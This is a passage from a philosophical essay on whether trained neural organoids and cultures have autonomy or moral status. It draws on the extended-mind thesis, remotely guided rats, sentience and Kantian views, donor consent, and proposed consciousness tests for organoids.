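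The objection to neural tissue is that it doesn't feed itself, because people or pumps supply its nutrients, and that it doesn't set the standard of success in its task. The first claim is partly true. Individual neurons carry out their own metabolism, and any supporting cells that grow among them help by clearing surplus glutamate, which can poison neurons. But an organoid has no structure that serves the whole tissue as a heart or gut serves an animal.

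An organoid depends on outside support far more than a premature baby in an incubator does. Machines keep the baby warm, feed her and may breathe for her, but her heart, liver and immune system still maintain one another. The machines fill gaps in an organisation that is mostly there. An organoid has no such organisation, and its nutrient supply stands in for nearly everything a body would do. The baby is still a living individual with needs of her own, but her case may not show that dependence on outside support matters little for an organoid. The important difference isn't that she will outgrow the incubator, since some adults need a ventilator for the rest of their lives.

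The comparison is also weak because the incubator and the coach have different standards of success. An incubator has a target temperature because babies do badly when they are cold, so its standard comes from the baby's needs. The pump that supplies a culture with nutrients similarly serves the culture's needs. But the coach adjusts its signals to keep a pole upright, which has no known benefit for the organoid.

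A living thing can rely on another body for an essential function and keep its own norms. A tapeworm, for example, has no gut and absorbs food that its host has already digested, but it is still an organism. However, the tapeworm grips the wall of the intestine and will starve if it lets go, while a culture does nothing to keep its pump running. A laboratory might discard cultures that play badly, in which case good play would help some of them survive. Even then, the technicians would be doing the regulating, and the culture would have no way to adjust its play in response to the threat.

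*Relational Autonomy* (2000), a collection edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, criticises the picture of the autonomous person as someone who needs nobody. People learn to govern themselves through care, language and education. On some relational accounts, autonomy also partly consists in having the right relations to others, so a person dominated by someone else isn't fully autonomous even if nothing is wrong with her mind.

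This is a good answer to anyone who thinks dependence and autonomy are opposites. But it doesn't show that coached tissue is autonomous, because these accounts concern persons who can develop values and trust their own judgment. They also distinguish relationships that support someone's capacity to direct her life from those that make her serve another person's purposes. If an organoid could be in a relationship at all, its relationship with a coach would look like the second kind.

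All three comparisons weaken the complaint about feeding but not the complaint about standards, which an experiment could address. The CL1 already has an automatic pump for nutrients. If the pump ran faster when a culture of human neurons played well, success would help to keep the culture alive. The experimenters would have made the rule, but a bacterium doesn't decide where sugar is either, and swimming toward it still serves the bacterium's own survival. The culture would come much closer to minimal agency in its task if it then changed its activity in ways that maintained its supply, and did so because of the supply. A yoked culture, fed at the same times regardless of its play, could help to show this. Nutrients act slowly compared with a game of Pong, so the experiment might well fail for reasons unrelated to agency.

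### Tissue and coach as one agent

It may be a mistake to consider the tissue alone. If the mouse organoid and its training algorithm together form a single agent, the algorithm is part of that agent rather than an outside influence on it.

*The Extended Mind* (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, gives the best-known argument for drawing boundaries this generously. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and goes there. Inga simply remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up. It matters that he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it contains.

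Like a notebook, the coach apparently kept its record of useful signals through the rests in which the mouse organoids lost their skill, so part of the combined system's memory may have been in the software. But Otto consults his notebook when he wants something, whereas an organoid cannot request a signal and receives one when a formula detects that performance has dropped. Buckareff's prosthesis counts as part of a person for much the same reason as the notebook does, because it helps the person carry out a decision he is already trying to make. Nobody has identified anything the organoid was trying to do before the coach was connected.

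Clark and Chalmers also observe that removing an external component can reduce someone's competence just as removing part of the brain would. By this test, the coach is a poor candidate for being part of a larger system, because switching it off while the pole is up would change nothing until the next attempt. Removing the trained encoder or decoder from the Doom system would end competent play at once, so they are better candidates for being part of a larger system with the human neurons. But the test is too broad on its own, because it would also include the electrodes, since unplugging them would end the game.

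Otto is already an agent, and the notebook extends what he can do. For tissue and software, the claim would have to be that the two combine to make a new agent. That isn't absurd, since no single neuron in Otto's head is a person either. But Clark and Chalmers's argument doesn't show that this happens here. To show that, we need the individuality condition from *Defining Agency*, which requires that the processes in a system need one another to keep going.

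The organoid and the coach, as physical things, do not meet this condition. The organoid stays alive without the coach as long as someone feeds it, and the computer runs without the organoid.

The condition also allows patterns of activity to count as processes, which makes the case a little stronger. The organoid's skill depends on the coach's signals, and the values that guide the choice of signals depend on how well the organoid performs. But when the organoid is gone, those values stay in the computer's memory until somebody deletes them. The formula that scores an attempt by how long the pole stays up doesn't depend on the organoid at all, so it remains an external constraint wherever one draws the boundary.

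A different hybrid system would be a serious candidate for minimal agency if the tissue's activity controlled both the pump that fed it and the computer's power supply, while the computer's signals kept that activity going. Each part would then fail without the other, and success in the task would help to sustain the system. The fact that engineers had designed it would be no more of an objection than Diana's plan is to the claim that Ernie's body keeps itself alive.

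## The remotely guided rat and the grounds of moral status

Even if trained tissue had no autonomy of any kind, that would rule out moral status only if moral status depends on autonomy. A rat steered by radio is a good test of that assumption, because most people already think we can wrong a rat, at least by hurting it for no good reason.

### Steering by whisker and reward

Talwar, Xu, Hawley and colleagues (2002), in *Rat navigation guided by remote control*, trained rats with brain stimulation instead of sounds and food. There were five rats, according to Science News' *Rescue Rat*, and each carried a backpack of electronics connected to three electrodes in its brain. Two electrodes were in the areas of cortex that process touch from the left and right whiskers. The third was in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres in the brain's reward system.

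The rats learned in a figure-eight maze. As a rat approached a turn, the team stimulated one of the whisker areas, which presumably felt like a touch on one side of the face. If the rat turned toward that side, the team stimulated the reward area. The reward pulses also kept the rats moving forward. Talwar told Science News that the rats worked this out in 5 or 10 minutes. After a week of training, they turned on cue without any reward, according to Innovations Report's *Remote-Controlled Rats*.

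An operator with a laptop could then guide the rats from up to 500 metres away. The rats went through pipes (Genome Biology, 2002), over broken concrete, up a tree and across a brightly lit arena that rats would normally avoid. Extra reward pulses got them to climb and jump. Randy Gallistel, a psychologist at Rutgers University, told CBS News that it had been obvious for decades that this was possible. Even if he is right, the case is useful to philosophers.

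Even continuous stimulation of the reward area could not make a rat jump from a dangerous height. "They're not zombies, they work with their instincts," Talwar said.

In *Automatic Training of Rat Cyborgs for Navigation*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2016) later replaced the human trainer with software, which makes their system more like the coached mouse organoids. They tested it on three rats. A camera films the rat in an eight-arm maze. From the images, the software calculates the rat's position and heading, then uses them to select a turning cue, a reward or no signal.

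The software also raises the strength of the reward by one level if the rat stays still for more than about three seconds at least four times in a trial, and lowers it by one level if the rat moves too fast to follow the cues. An expert wrote these rules, so the software, unlike the organoids' coach, doesn't learn which signals work. People set a safe range of strengths for each rat beforehand, because too strong a pulse would injure it.

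### Why outside control leaves the rat's status alone

If an operator steers one of these rats into a burning building and it burns its feet, the fact that outside signals sent it there is no reason to think the burn doesn't matter. If anything, the operator is more to blame than someone who failed to rescue a rat that had wandered in. Robin Murphy, who develops search-and-rescue robots, told Science News that disaster sites can be scorching or have no oxygen, and that she was uneasy about sending even a rat into danger.

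The argument that outside control rules out moral status assumes that a creature heavily dependent on outside manipulation is not autonomous, and that a creature without autonomy has no moral status. The guided rat shows that at least one of these assumptions is false. The rat is arguably autonomous, since it uses its own instincts and refuses the dangerous jump, and in that case the first assumption is false. If it is not autonomous, the second is false, because the rat still has moral status.

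It would not help a defender to reply that the tissue is under much tighter control than the rat, which could at least refuse to jump. The rat could be controlled more tightly too. *A Novel Method for the Locomotion Control of a Rat Robot* describes steering rats by stimulating deeper brain areas, because the trained responses to whisker cues fade after the experiments end. Even if electrodes drove the rat's leg muscles and left it no control over where it went, it would still feel the fire.

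The weaker claim that outside control only reduces moral status is no more plausible, because it implies that a burn matters less while the backpack is switched on. The rat's status also cannot come only from the free life it leads between sessions, since a rat that had worn electrodes from birth would feel a burn just as much.

The method of control is evidence that things can go well or badly for the rat. A car needs no reward to turn left, but the operator of a guided rat has to offer it something it wants. In Talwar's words, the rats "work for pleasure". There is good evidence that the rats want the pulses, since Yu and colleagues set the strength of the reward by letting each rat press a bar to obtain it. Whether the rats enjoy the pulses is less certain. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that the brain systems for wanting and liking can act independently, so an animal may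 work hard for stimulation that gives it little pleasure.

There is no such evidence about trained tissue. DishBrain's designers used a theory to choose the pulses that followed a hit, and nobody had first shown that a human or mouse culture would work to get them. A rat also has a complete brain and guards its injuries, which are reasons to think it can suffer whether or not it wears the backpack. The rat is a counterexample to a general rule about outside control, but it gives us no reason to believe that tissue has moral status. To decide whether tissue does, we need to know what gives anything moral status, and philosophers have several competing answers.

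### Sentience

Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question about animals is "Can they suffer?", not whether they can reason or talk. Peter Singer developed the idea in *Animal Liberation* (1975), arguing that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have interests. A mouse has an interest in not being kicked along the road because the kick would hurt, whereas a stone has no interests. Singer also argues that similar interests deserve equal consideration whatever the species.

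On this view, training makes no difference in itself. An organoid that can feel pain has some moral status even if it fails at every task, but if it feels nothing, learning to balance a pole doesn't give it any. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Brain Cells, Slime Mould, and Sentience Semantics* compares the Pong-playing neurons with slime mould, a single-celled organism that can recreate the layout of real transport networks as it searches for food. Few people think a gardener wrongs a slime mould by digging it up. Tamra Lysaght makes a similar point in Science in Public's *Does a brain in a dish have moral rights?*, saying that even human-like intelligence wouldn't necessarily give a system moral status. She has written about the ethics of these systems with Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs.

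Hardly anyone denies that the capacity to suffer is enough for some moral status, but whether it is necessary is much more controversial. David Chalmers imagines a creature he calls a Vulcan, which is conscious and has serious projects but never feels pleasure, pain or any emotion. Killing a Vulcan to save a few minutes seems monstrous, even though the Vulcan can't suffer.

Lavazza and Reichlin (2023), in *Human Brain Organoids*, doubt that experience without any good or bad feeling is realistic. They may be right, but the thought experiment only requires that a Vulcan be possible. A better reply is to accept the example and say that consciousness of any kind is enough for moral status. This concession makes little difference for neural tissue, which would still need to have experiences.

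Others object that we can't tell which things are sentient, so we should go by something we can observe, such as how a being behaves and interacts with those who already have moral status. Lavazza and Reichlin answer with the philosopher Leonard Dung's distinction between what gives a being moral status and how we find out whether it has any. An organoid with no way of acting on its surroundings could have experiences that a test of behaviour would miss, as a completely paralysed patient can. The difficulty of detecting sentience is serious, and it is a reason to look for better evidence.

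### Rational agency

Immanuel Kant offers the best support for linking moral status to autonomy. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argues that rational beings are ends in themselves, whom nobody may treat merely as a means. Their dignity rests on their autonomy, which for Kant is the capacity to govern themselves by a moral law that comes from their own reason. He holds that beings without reason have only the value of things.

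A mouse organoid or a human neural culture plainly lacks this capacity, but the training algorithm isn't the reason, because untrained tissue lacks it too. A person also keeps the capacity while someone manipulates him. When the scientists press their button and make Professor Plum's reasoning more selfish, the manipulation may excuse him for the murder, but it doesn't make it permissible to torture him. So even someone who accepts Kant's view can't infer a loss of moral status from an algorithm's influence.

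The most serious difficulty for Kant's view is that newborn babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities don't govern themselves by reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* sets out several responses. One can base status on an attribute that more human beings share, extend full status by "courtesy" or "proxy" to those who lack the attribute, or stop basing status on individual attributes. The courtesy response seems to give the wrong reason for a baby's status. A nurse who neglects a baby wrongs the baby, even if no rational adult has extended the baby any courtesy.

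Kant's treatment of animals has a similar fault. He thought cruelty to animals was wrong mainly because it makes people more likely to be cruel to one another. But hurting a rat is likely to harden someone's character because the rat suffers, which is why we don't have the same worry about a researcher who runs 20 volts through a hydrogel.

A Kantian can fall back on the more moderate view that rational agency gives a being full moral status, while something else, perhaps sentience, gives other beings a lower status. This view accounts for the rat much better. It also means that a lack of reason is not enough to rule out moral status for neural tissue, since the tissue might qualify for the lower status.

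### A good of one's own

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that animals, too, are ends in themselves. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she argues that when we treat our own aims as worth pursuing, we assume that what is good for us matters because things can be good or bad for us, and not only because we are rational. Things can be good or bad for animals too, so consistency requires us to care about what is good for them.

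Oil is good for an engine in the sense that it helps the engine work. Korsgaard thinks an animal, unlike an engine, has a good in a fuller sense, because it is aware of its own condition and pursues what is good for it.

On an account like Korsgaard's, unlike one that only counts pleasures, guiding the rat could be bad for it even if the rat enjoyed it throughout. Talwar said the rat "feels nirvana" when the reward pulses arrive. If so, a day on the rubble could contain more pleasure than a day in the nest. But a rat's reward system normally leads it toward food, mates and shelter, and the operator uses that system to lead the rat somewhere that offers none of these.

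Nutrients and the right temperature are good for a culture of human or mouse neurons at least in the way that oil is good for an engine. They may be good for it in a stronger sense, because the cells, unlike an engine, repair and maintain themselves. But skin cells in a dish do this too, and success at Pong or pole balancing has no known benefit for the neurons in either sense.

A critic can say that this account either grants moral status far too widely or repeats the sentience view. If self-maintenance were enough, we would have duties to skin cells. Paul Taylor argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every living organism has a good of its own that deserves respect, but he meant whole organisms, and a cell culture may not be one. If the account requires experience, it seems to add nothing to Singer's.

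Korsgaard can reply that experience is only a condition for having a good in the fuller sense, and that the good itself, like the rat's, includes more than pleasant feelings. That is a fair answer for animals, but the two views still have nearly the same implications for tissue, because if the tissue experiences nothing, it has no such good for us to neglect.

### Desire and agency without feeling

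In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), the Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan (not to be confused with Brett Kagan) suggests that agency may be enough for moral standing even without sentience. By agency he means having preferences and acting on them, which is considerably more than minimal agency. A sophisticated robot that cared how its plans turned out, but felt nothing, might then have a moral claim on us not to wreck them.

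Recent writers have applied similar ideas to AI systems. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini discuss programs that use a language model to form plans, remember them and act on them. They argue that such programs may have desires, that things may therefore go well or badly for them, and that wellbeing may not require consciousness. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, treats robust agency, like consciousness, as a possible route to moral status.

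An AI system gets whatever aims it has largely from training, so someone who thinks those aims could matter morally can't dismiss neural tissue just because an algorithm trained it. On these accounts, training might even give the tissue moral status. If training somehow produced an organoid that wanted the pole to stay up, it would have created a desire that we could then frustrate.

A rat stops working for food when it no longer wants it. No published result comes close to showing similar behavior in the mouse organoids or any other neural tissue.

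It is also hard to say how much agency would be enough. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that the properties philosophers usually cite come in degrees, so a theory has to justify its threshold as well as its choice of property. A threshold low enough to include a trained culture might also include bacteria that swim toward sugar. A defender can require that the agent represent an outcome and value it. This excludes bacteria on most accounts, but it would also exclude any tissue that hasn't passed something like the test with the rat and the food.

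The deeper objection is that without feeling, nothing can matter to the agent. A chess program acts to protect its queen, but nobody wrongs it by taking the queen. The usual reply is that a frustrated desire can matter even to someone who never feels the frustration. Suppose a woman wants her friends to be loyal, but they mock her behind her back for years and she never finds out. Something has gone badly for her, even though she never feels worse for it.

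This example shows that harm need not be felt, but not that something incapable of feeling can be harmed, because the woman is conscious and cares about her friends in a way that presumably involves feeling. An unfeeling robot might care in some other way, but the example doesn't help us decide whether it does. The objection therefore seems to me stronger than the reply, though not strong enough to rule out the view.

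Lavazza and Reichlin raise a different objection, that theories basing moral status on desires and plans exclude people who have lost the ability to form any. This is a good objection to making desire necessary for moral status, but it doesn't apply to Shelly Kagan's suggestion, which keeps sentience as one way to qualify and adds agency as another.

### Whether it matters that the cells are human

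If a culture of human neurons and a culture of mouse neurons had the same number of cells, the same pattern of activity and the same score at Pong, and one of them had moral status, would the other have it too? DishBrain came fairly close to this comparison.

On each of the views so far, species makes no difference in itself, though it could still be useful evidence. Exame's *Células cerebrais humanas podem virar computadores* (2026) reports that researchers choose human organoids for computing partly because human neurons form more complex circuits. If more complex circuits are more likely to support experience, human tissue is somewhat more likely to be sentient. But that reason no longer applies when we stipulate that the two cultures work alike.

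Lavazza and Reichlin leave room for a stronger role for human origin. They suggest that a sentient human organoid would probably rank below higher mammals but might rank above a mouse or a parrot, just as we generally give more weight to a human being than to a member of another species. But an organoid is human in the way a kidney or a skin graft is, which doesn't make it a human being. One may think that every human being has a special status, including those with the most severe disabilities, without thinking that everything made of human cells shares it. Accounts that base this status on belonging to a family or a community don't obviously extend it to the organoid either, because it doesn't belong to one.

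Singer would call the preference for the human organoid speciesism, by analogy with racism. The analogy is disputed, but the burden of proof seems to lie with those who think species matters here. If two pieces of tissue felt the same pain, it is hard to see why the pain would be worse in the one grown from a person's cheek cells.

Some people think embryos should be protected because of what they can become. Many countries forbid destructive research on human embryos after 14 days, and Lavazza and Reichlin consider whether a similar limit could apply to organoids that might become sentient. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because an embryo tends to develop into an organism with full consciousness and an organoid does not.

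The argument from potential is controversial even for embryos, since a potential holder of a right doesn't usually have the right yet, just as a prince who will be king can't yet give a king's orders. For organoids, it is also hard to say what counts as potential. Scientists have grown whole mice from induced pluripotent stem cells, which can be made from skin cells, with the help of other embryonic cells that form the placenta. If potential includes anything that cells could become with enough laboratory help, then mouse and human skin cells have it too.

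Shelly Kagan proposed in *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016) that moral status may also depend on what an individual could have been. A human being whose brain was damaged before birth will never be a person, in the sense of a rational and self-aware being, but could have been one. Kagan calls such an individual a modal person and suggests that this may give him a higher status than an animal with the same abilities. An organoid doesn't fit the description well, because no individual would have grown up with a mind if the laboratory hadn't steered the stem cells into forming cortex.

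The species can also matter because of how researchers obtain the cells. Brett Kagan and colleagues point out that taking neurons from animals requires killing more animals as the work expands, whereas stem cells from a small donation can supply large numbers of neurons. Mouse stem cells avoid most of the killing too, so this is a difference between methods rather than species. Kagan and colleagues also appeal to a "subsidiarity principle", that researchers should run tests on whatever has the lowest moral status, and conclude that cultures should replace laboratory animals where possible. This conclusion assumes that cultures have a lower moral status than mice, which is reasonable for current cultures, but researchers would have to check it again for tissue that was more likely to be sentient.

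### What donors can claim

People who donate cells have claims of their own, whether or not the tissue has any. Someone who gave a skin sample for cancer research may object to its becoming part of a computer, even if the computer can't feel anything.

A 2026 article in *Nature* argues that the consent donors usually give doesn't clearly cover this use, according to Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate*. Many donors sign a broad consent to future biomedical research, and most probably expect their cells to help with disease. The forms rarely mention engineering or commercial computing. Exame reports that the article treats consent as a more immediate problem than whether organoids might become conscious.

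They compare it with what happened to the Havasupai, a Native American people. In the 1990s, members of the tribe gave blood for diabetes research. They later discovered that researchers had also used it to study ancestry and mental illness, and the dispute went to court.

The *Nature* paper recommends independent committees to oversee biocomputing and ranks three ways of obtaining cells. Researchers should preferably establish new stem cell lines from donors who explicitly agree to biocomputing. If they can't, they should ask earlier donors for consent again. If neither is feasible, a committee should decide whether researchers may use the existing samples.

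Starting new lines looks practical. Brett Kagan and colleagues note that donating the cells carries minimal risk and that a few donors could supply many systems. They say this to show that consent need not delay research, but it also gives researchers less excuse to rely on old samples. The strongest excuse is probably that a laboratory that switches to a new line can no longer compare its results directly with years of earlier work.

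Someone who donates cells for a purpose should keep some say over their use after they leave her body, unlike someone who sells a car, who can't dictate where the buyer drives it. Similarly, someone who gives money to a cancer charity has a legitimate complaint if the charity spends it on a video game, even if she would never have noticed. Hank Greely made a similar point about consent, telling Undark that particularly controversial areas need "something more than just a blanket consent".

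Deciding what to tell donors is harder. Stanford's *2025 Asilomar Conference on Oversight of Neural Organoids* (2026) asks what donors should know if researchers might use their cells to make brain-like structures, transplant them into animals or keep them alive for years. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural Organoids Ethical and Governance considerations* also stresses that broad consent must be sufficiently informed, since research outside the UK suggests that neural organoids may cause particular public concern. A form that listed every possible application would be out of date within a few years, and few people would read it. Letting donors follow what happens to their cells and withdraw from future projects, as some have said they want, might respect their wishes better.

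If an organoid could suffer, the donor's permission wouldn't entitle a laboratory to hurt it, just as a parent's permission wouldn't entitle a laboratory to hurt a child.

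## Whether trained neural tissue could be sentient, and what caution requires

An organoid can't report a feeling, and it has no muscles to flinch with. Lucia Melloni of Ruhr University Bochum and Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France therefore propose checking whether it detects patterns the way people do when they consciously perceive something. Their article, published in *Neuron* on 11 November 2026, describes eight tests for human brain organoids. Weiler (2026) reports in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* that Melloni doesn't believe current organoids are conscious but thinks future ones might be and wants tests ready before then.

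### Pulses in place of syllables

The method comes from experiments in which people listen to sounds. 5-tv.ru's *Научат думать?* describes someone who hears "ba-ba-ba-ba-bu" repeatedly. Her brain can register the change from "ba" to "bu" without conscious analysis. After a few repetitions she also expects the "bu", so "ba-ba-ba-ba-ba" sounds wrong to her, even though its syllables are all the same.

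Melloni and Dehaene replace the syllables with electrical pulses, where A is a pulse at one electrode and B is a pulse at another. The experimenter repeats one sequence many times, then delivers a test sequence and measures the response to its ending.

| Usual sequence | Test sequence | Does the stimulus change at the end? | Does the ending break the usual pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAAA | AAAAB | Yes | Yes |
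| AAAAB | AAAAB | Yes | No |
| AAAAB | AAAAA | No | Yes |
| AAAAB | AAAA and then silence | No pulse arrives | Yes |

Tissue can respond strongly to AAAAB after a run of AAAAA without having stored any pattern. Neurons tend to respond less to pulses that keep arriving at the same place, and the B pulse arrives at a different place, where the cells have not just been stimulated. This effect does not easily explain a strong response to AAAAA when AAAAB is the usual sequence, because the last pulse arrives where repetition has reduced the response most. Researchers call the first change local and the second global. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* explains that the global kind requires a memory of the rule that lasts from one sequence to the next.

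Fatigue could still produce a false pass. If the usual sequence makes up four-fifths of each session, electrode A delivers an average of 4.2 pulses per sequence when AAAAB is usual and 4.8 when AAAAA is usual. An experimenter who compares the responses to a rare and a common AAAAA will therefore be testing a less fatigued pathway in the session where it is rare. Extra A pulses between sequences would even out the totals.

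5-tv.ru reports that it is especially important whether the tissue reacts when an expected pulse doesn't arrive. A burst of spikes at that moment can't be a direct response to a pulse. But even an isolated retina can pass a simple test of this kind. In *Detection and prediction of periodic patterns by the retina* (2007), Schwartz and colleagues found that isolated salamander and mouse retinas respond when a flash is missing from a regular series, at a time that fits the rhythm.

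The eight tests differ in how much processing they demand, and only some of that processing is associated with consciousness in people. *The Neural Representation of Sequences* (2015), an earlier paper that Dehaene co-wrote, describes five levels of sequence knowledge, which helps explain how such tests can get harder. At the lowest level, a brain has learned which item tends to follow which, and after how long. At the second, it treats a recurring group of items as a unit. At the third, it learns an item's position in the sequence, at the fourth an abstract pattern, and at the fifth patterns nested inside one another, like clauses in a sentence.

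To test whether an organoid has learned an abstract pattern, an experimenter could train it on AAAAB and CCCCD, where each letter stands for a pulse at one electrode, then try EEEEE and EEEEF at two new electrodes. If the tissue responded more to EEEEE, which breaks the rule "four the same, then a different one", it would have applied that rule to electrodes where it had not been stimulated before. Fatigue at particular electrodes couldn't explain that result.

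Nobody appears to have run the eight tests on an organoid. Anyone who does will need recordings from before the training, because organoids produce orderly activity by themselves. ScienceBlog's *The first sparks of thought appear long before experience* describes human forebrain organoids whose neurons fired in bursts of about a tenth of a second. A minority of the neurons fired in the same order every time, although the tissue had never had any sensory input. An organoid might respond more to one sequence than another just because that sequence fits this built-in order.

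### What a pass or a failure would mean

The evidence linking responses to broken patterns with consciousness comes from people who can say what they noticed. In a 2009 study, Bekinschtein, Dehaene and colleagues found that the brain responded to a changed sound even in distracted listeners and in patients in a vegetative state. The response to a broken pattern appeared only in listeners who were aware of the pattern. An organoid that passed the harder tests would be doing something that people seem to do only when conscious.

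Passing the test doesn't show that a system is conscious, since a few lines of code can store "four As, then a B" and flag an exception. To infer consciousness from a pass, we need a theory of consciousness. Dehaene supports global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, such as memory, planning and speech. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe their account of consciousness as purely computational. If they are right, it doesn't matter in principle whether the system is made of human tissue, mouse tissue or no tissue at all. Even then, a pass would be incomplete evidence, because a small circuit might detect the broken pattern without making that information available to other processes.

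The same result would lead to different conclusions under other theories. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how much the parts of a system affect one another as a unified whole, so an organoid could be slightly conscious even if it failed all eight tests. Other theories trace feeling to the midbrain and brainstem, which would mean that an organoid made only of cortex could pass all eight tests without feeling anything. *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* (Owen, Huang and Duclos, 2023) applied three theories to human organoids, which show no behaviour to judge them by.

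Experiments haven't settled which theory is right. An international group tested the workspace theory against integrated information theory, registering the predictions, methods and interpretations in advance so that nobody could adjust them to fit the data (University of Birmingham's *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test*). The results challenged critical predictions of both theories, according to McGill University's *Landmark collaboration probes the foundations of consciousness*.

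Hakwan Lau and colleagues raise a more general problem in another *Neuron* paper. Researchers often compare brain activity when people consciously see a stimulus with brain activity when something prevents them from consciously seeing it. As The Brighter Side's *As AI systems evolve could they really become conscious?* explains, whatever prevents conscious sight usually also weakens the brain's processing of the stimulus, so the difference in activity may reflect processing in general. The same problem seems to apply to broken patterns, because a distracted listener is less aware of the pattern but also has less attention and memory to spare for it. If the brain's response to a broken pattern depends on attention and memory, the same response in an organoid would be good evidence of memory but not much evidence of experience.

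Failing the test is also inconclusive. Strauss and colleagues found in 2015 that the response to a broken pattern disappears during sleep, including the stage in which people have many of their most vivid dreams, so a person can fail the test while having a terrifying dream. An organoid might also fail because the electrodes were in the wrong places, or because its memory didn't last from one sequence to the next.

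Some researchers look for simpler signs. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* describes measuring synchrony, rhythm and entropy to quantify "proto-conscious" states. Although these measurements are easier to make, they are harder to interpret, because neurons are also highly synchronised in some epileptic seizures during which people lose consciousness. A better-tested alternative is the perturbational complexity index, which measures the complexity of the cortex's response to a magnetic pulse. It distinguishes well between waking patients and those in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. But infants score differently from adults, so it is unclear what score would indicate consciousness in an organoid.

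The eight tests also can't be used to determine whether an experience is pleasant or unpleasant, since a creature might notice a broken pattern and be completely indifferent to it. A pass would therefore leave open whether the creature can suffer, which is the most important question for anyone who thinks moral status depends on that capacity.

### From prediction error to suffering

In DishBrain, the human and mouse cultures received unpredictable pulses after every miss. The Polish site Geekweek describes stimulation of this sort as "unpleasant", which assumes exactly what nobody has shown. But Stephen Milford, David Shaw and Georg Starke argue in *Playing Brains* that the experimenters' own theory gives us a reason to worry. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

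1. Neural cultures tend to reduce uncertainty about their input, as the free energy principle implies.
2. In a conscious system, an increase in uncertainty feels bad and a decrease feels good.
3. DishBrain's training works by increasing uncertainty after a miss.
4. Therefore, if a system like DishBrain became conscious, its training would make it feel bad.

The second premise comes from the neuropsychologist Mark Solms. He developed his account of consciousness partly with Karl Friston, a co-author of the DishBrain paper, so it is plausible to connect that account to DishBrain. Still, Brett Kagan and his colleagues could accept the free energy principle as an account of learning and reject Solms's account of feeling.

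Milford and colleagues doubt that DishBrain's million or so neurons are enough for consciousness, compared with almost 100 billion in a human brain. Their concern is with more complex successors. They also consider four conditions that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks are necessary for suffering. The system must be conscious, have a model of itself, have preferences that can be frustrated, and be unable to distance itself from the bad state. They conclude that the experiment provides no clear evidence of suffering but is compatible with all four conditions.

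The argument is valuable because it shows that a training method could cause harm. A system that learned by avoiding something bad would encounter it most often while still learning. But the argument's step from uncertainty to feeling bad is weak.

Many surprises are enjoyable, including the ending of a good joke and a lottery win, which involves a large prediction error. Supporters of the theory can reply that pleasure depends on how quickly uncertainty falls, so a joke is funny because the listener resolves the surprise almost at once. This reply is reasonable, but it changes what the theory implies about training. Random pulses would then feel bad mainly while uncertainty was rising, and the return of the ball might feel good.

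Pain can also be entirely predictable. A patient who knows that her knee will hurt on every stair still feels the pain. A supporter of the view that uncertainty feels bad can say that her body has a deeper expectation, built in by evolution, of being undamaged, and that the pain violates it. That may be right, but then the bad feeling comes from a departure from what the body needs, not from uncertainty as such. Solms writes of departures from a homeostatic settling point, such as the right temperature or blood sugar. Nobody has found that irregular pulses disturb any such point in a culture. DishBrain's results are also awkward for the uncertainty view, since the entropy of the cultures' firing rose more after silence than after random pulses. If that entropy measured distress, silence would have been more distressing than the pulses.

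Solms also traces feeling to the upper brainstem, which monitors the body's needs, and DishBrain contains only cortical cells. The culture therefore lacks the part that produces feelings, according to the theory that Milford and colleagues use. Another structure could in principle do the same job, but someone would have to show that a culture contains one.

They infer that DishBrain may have a rudimentary self-model because such models help organisms adapt to changing surroundings, and DishBrain adapts. This inference is weak because DishBrain could adapt without a self-model. Their reason for doubting that DishBrain is conscious is also weaker than it looks. They point out that the type and arrangement of neurons matter more than the number, since the cerebellum has a huge number of neurons but seems to contribute little to consciousness. A small number of neurons may not rule out consciousness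 either, since a honeybee has only about a million and some scientists think bees have feelings. If DishBrain isn't conscious, this is probably because of how its cells are arranged, and adding more cells in the same flat layer might not change that.

The argument also applies better to some kinds of training than to others. The mouse organoids that balanced a pole received regular pairs of pulses, a much more predictable training signal than DishBrain's, although an organoid might not have been able to predict when the pulses would arrive. The Braille organoids, which were human, received no feedback.

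### Four organoids and a pain signal

The problem is easier to see in a system that Sergiu Pașca's team at Stanford University described in *Human assembloid model of the ascending neural sensory pathway* (2025). The team joined four human organoids of different types into a structure called an assembloid. One organoid contains sensory neurons, and the others resemble the spinal cord, the thalamus and the cortex. Together they reproduce the main route by which pain signals travel to the brain.

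When the researchers applied capsaicin, the substance that makes chilli peppers hot, the first organoid became active and the signal spread through the whole chain. Press.lv's *Компьютер из человеческих клеток* reports that a mutation associated with heightened sensitivity to pain made the activity more synchronised, and that the tissue seemed to "experience" the signal more intensely.

Capsaicin hurts people by activating the same kind of sensory neuron that the assembloid contains. Alta Charo, a specialist in law and bioethics, says that the assembloid nonetheless lacks the circuitry to feel pain (KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026)). Melloni likewise distinguishes the tissue's response from a subjective sensation.

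Signals of injury don't always cause pain. Under general anaesthesia, a surgical cut still sends signals up the patient's spinal cord, and her heart rate may rise, but she feels no pain. A few people with damage to parts of the brain that deal with emotion have a condition called pain asymbolia, in which they say that a pinprick is painful but don't mind it. The assembloid contains none of these emotional circuits, so even if it could register the signal in some minimal way, it is hard to see what would make the signal unpleasant.

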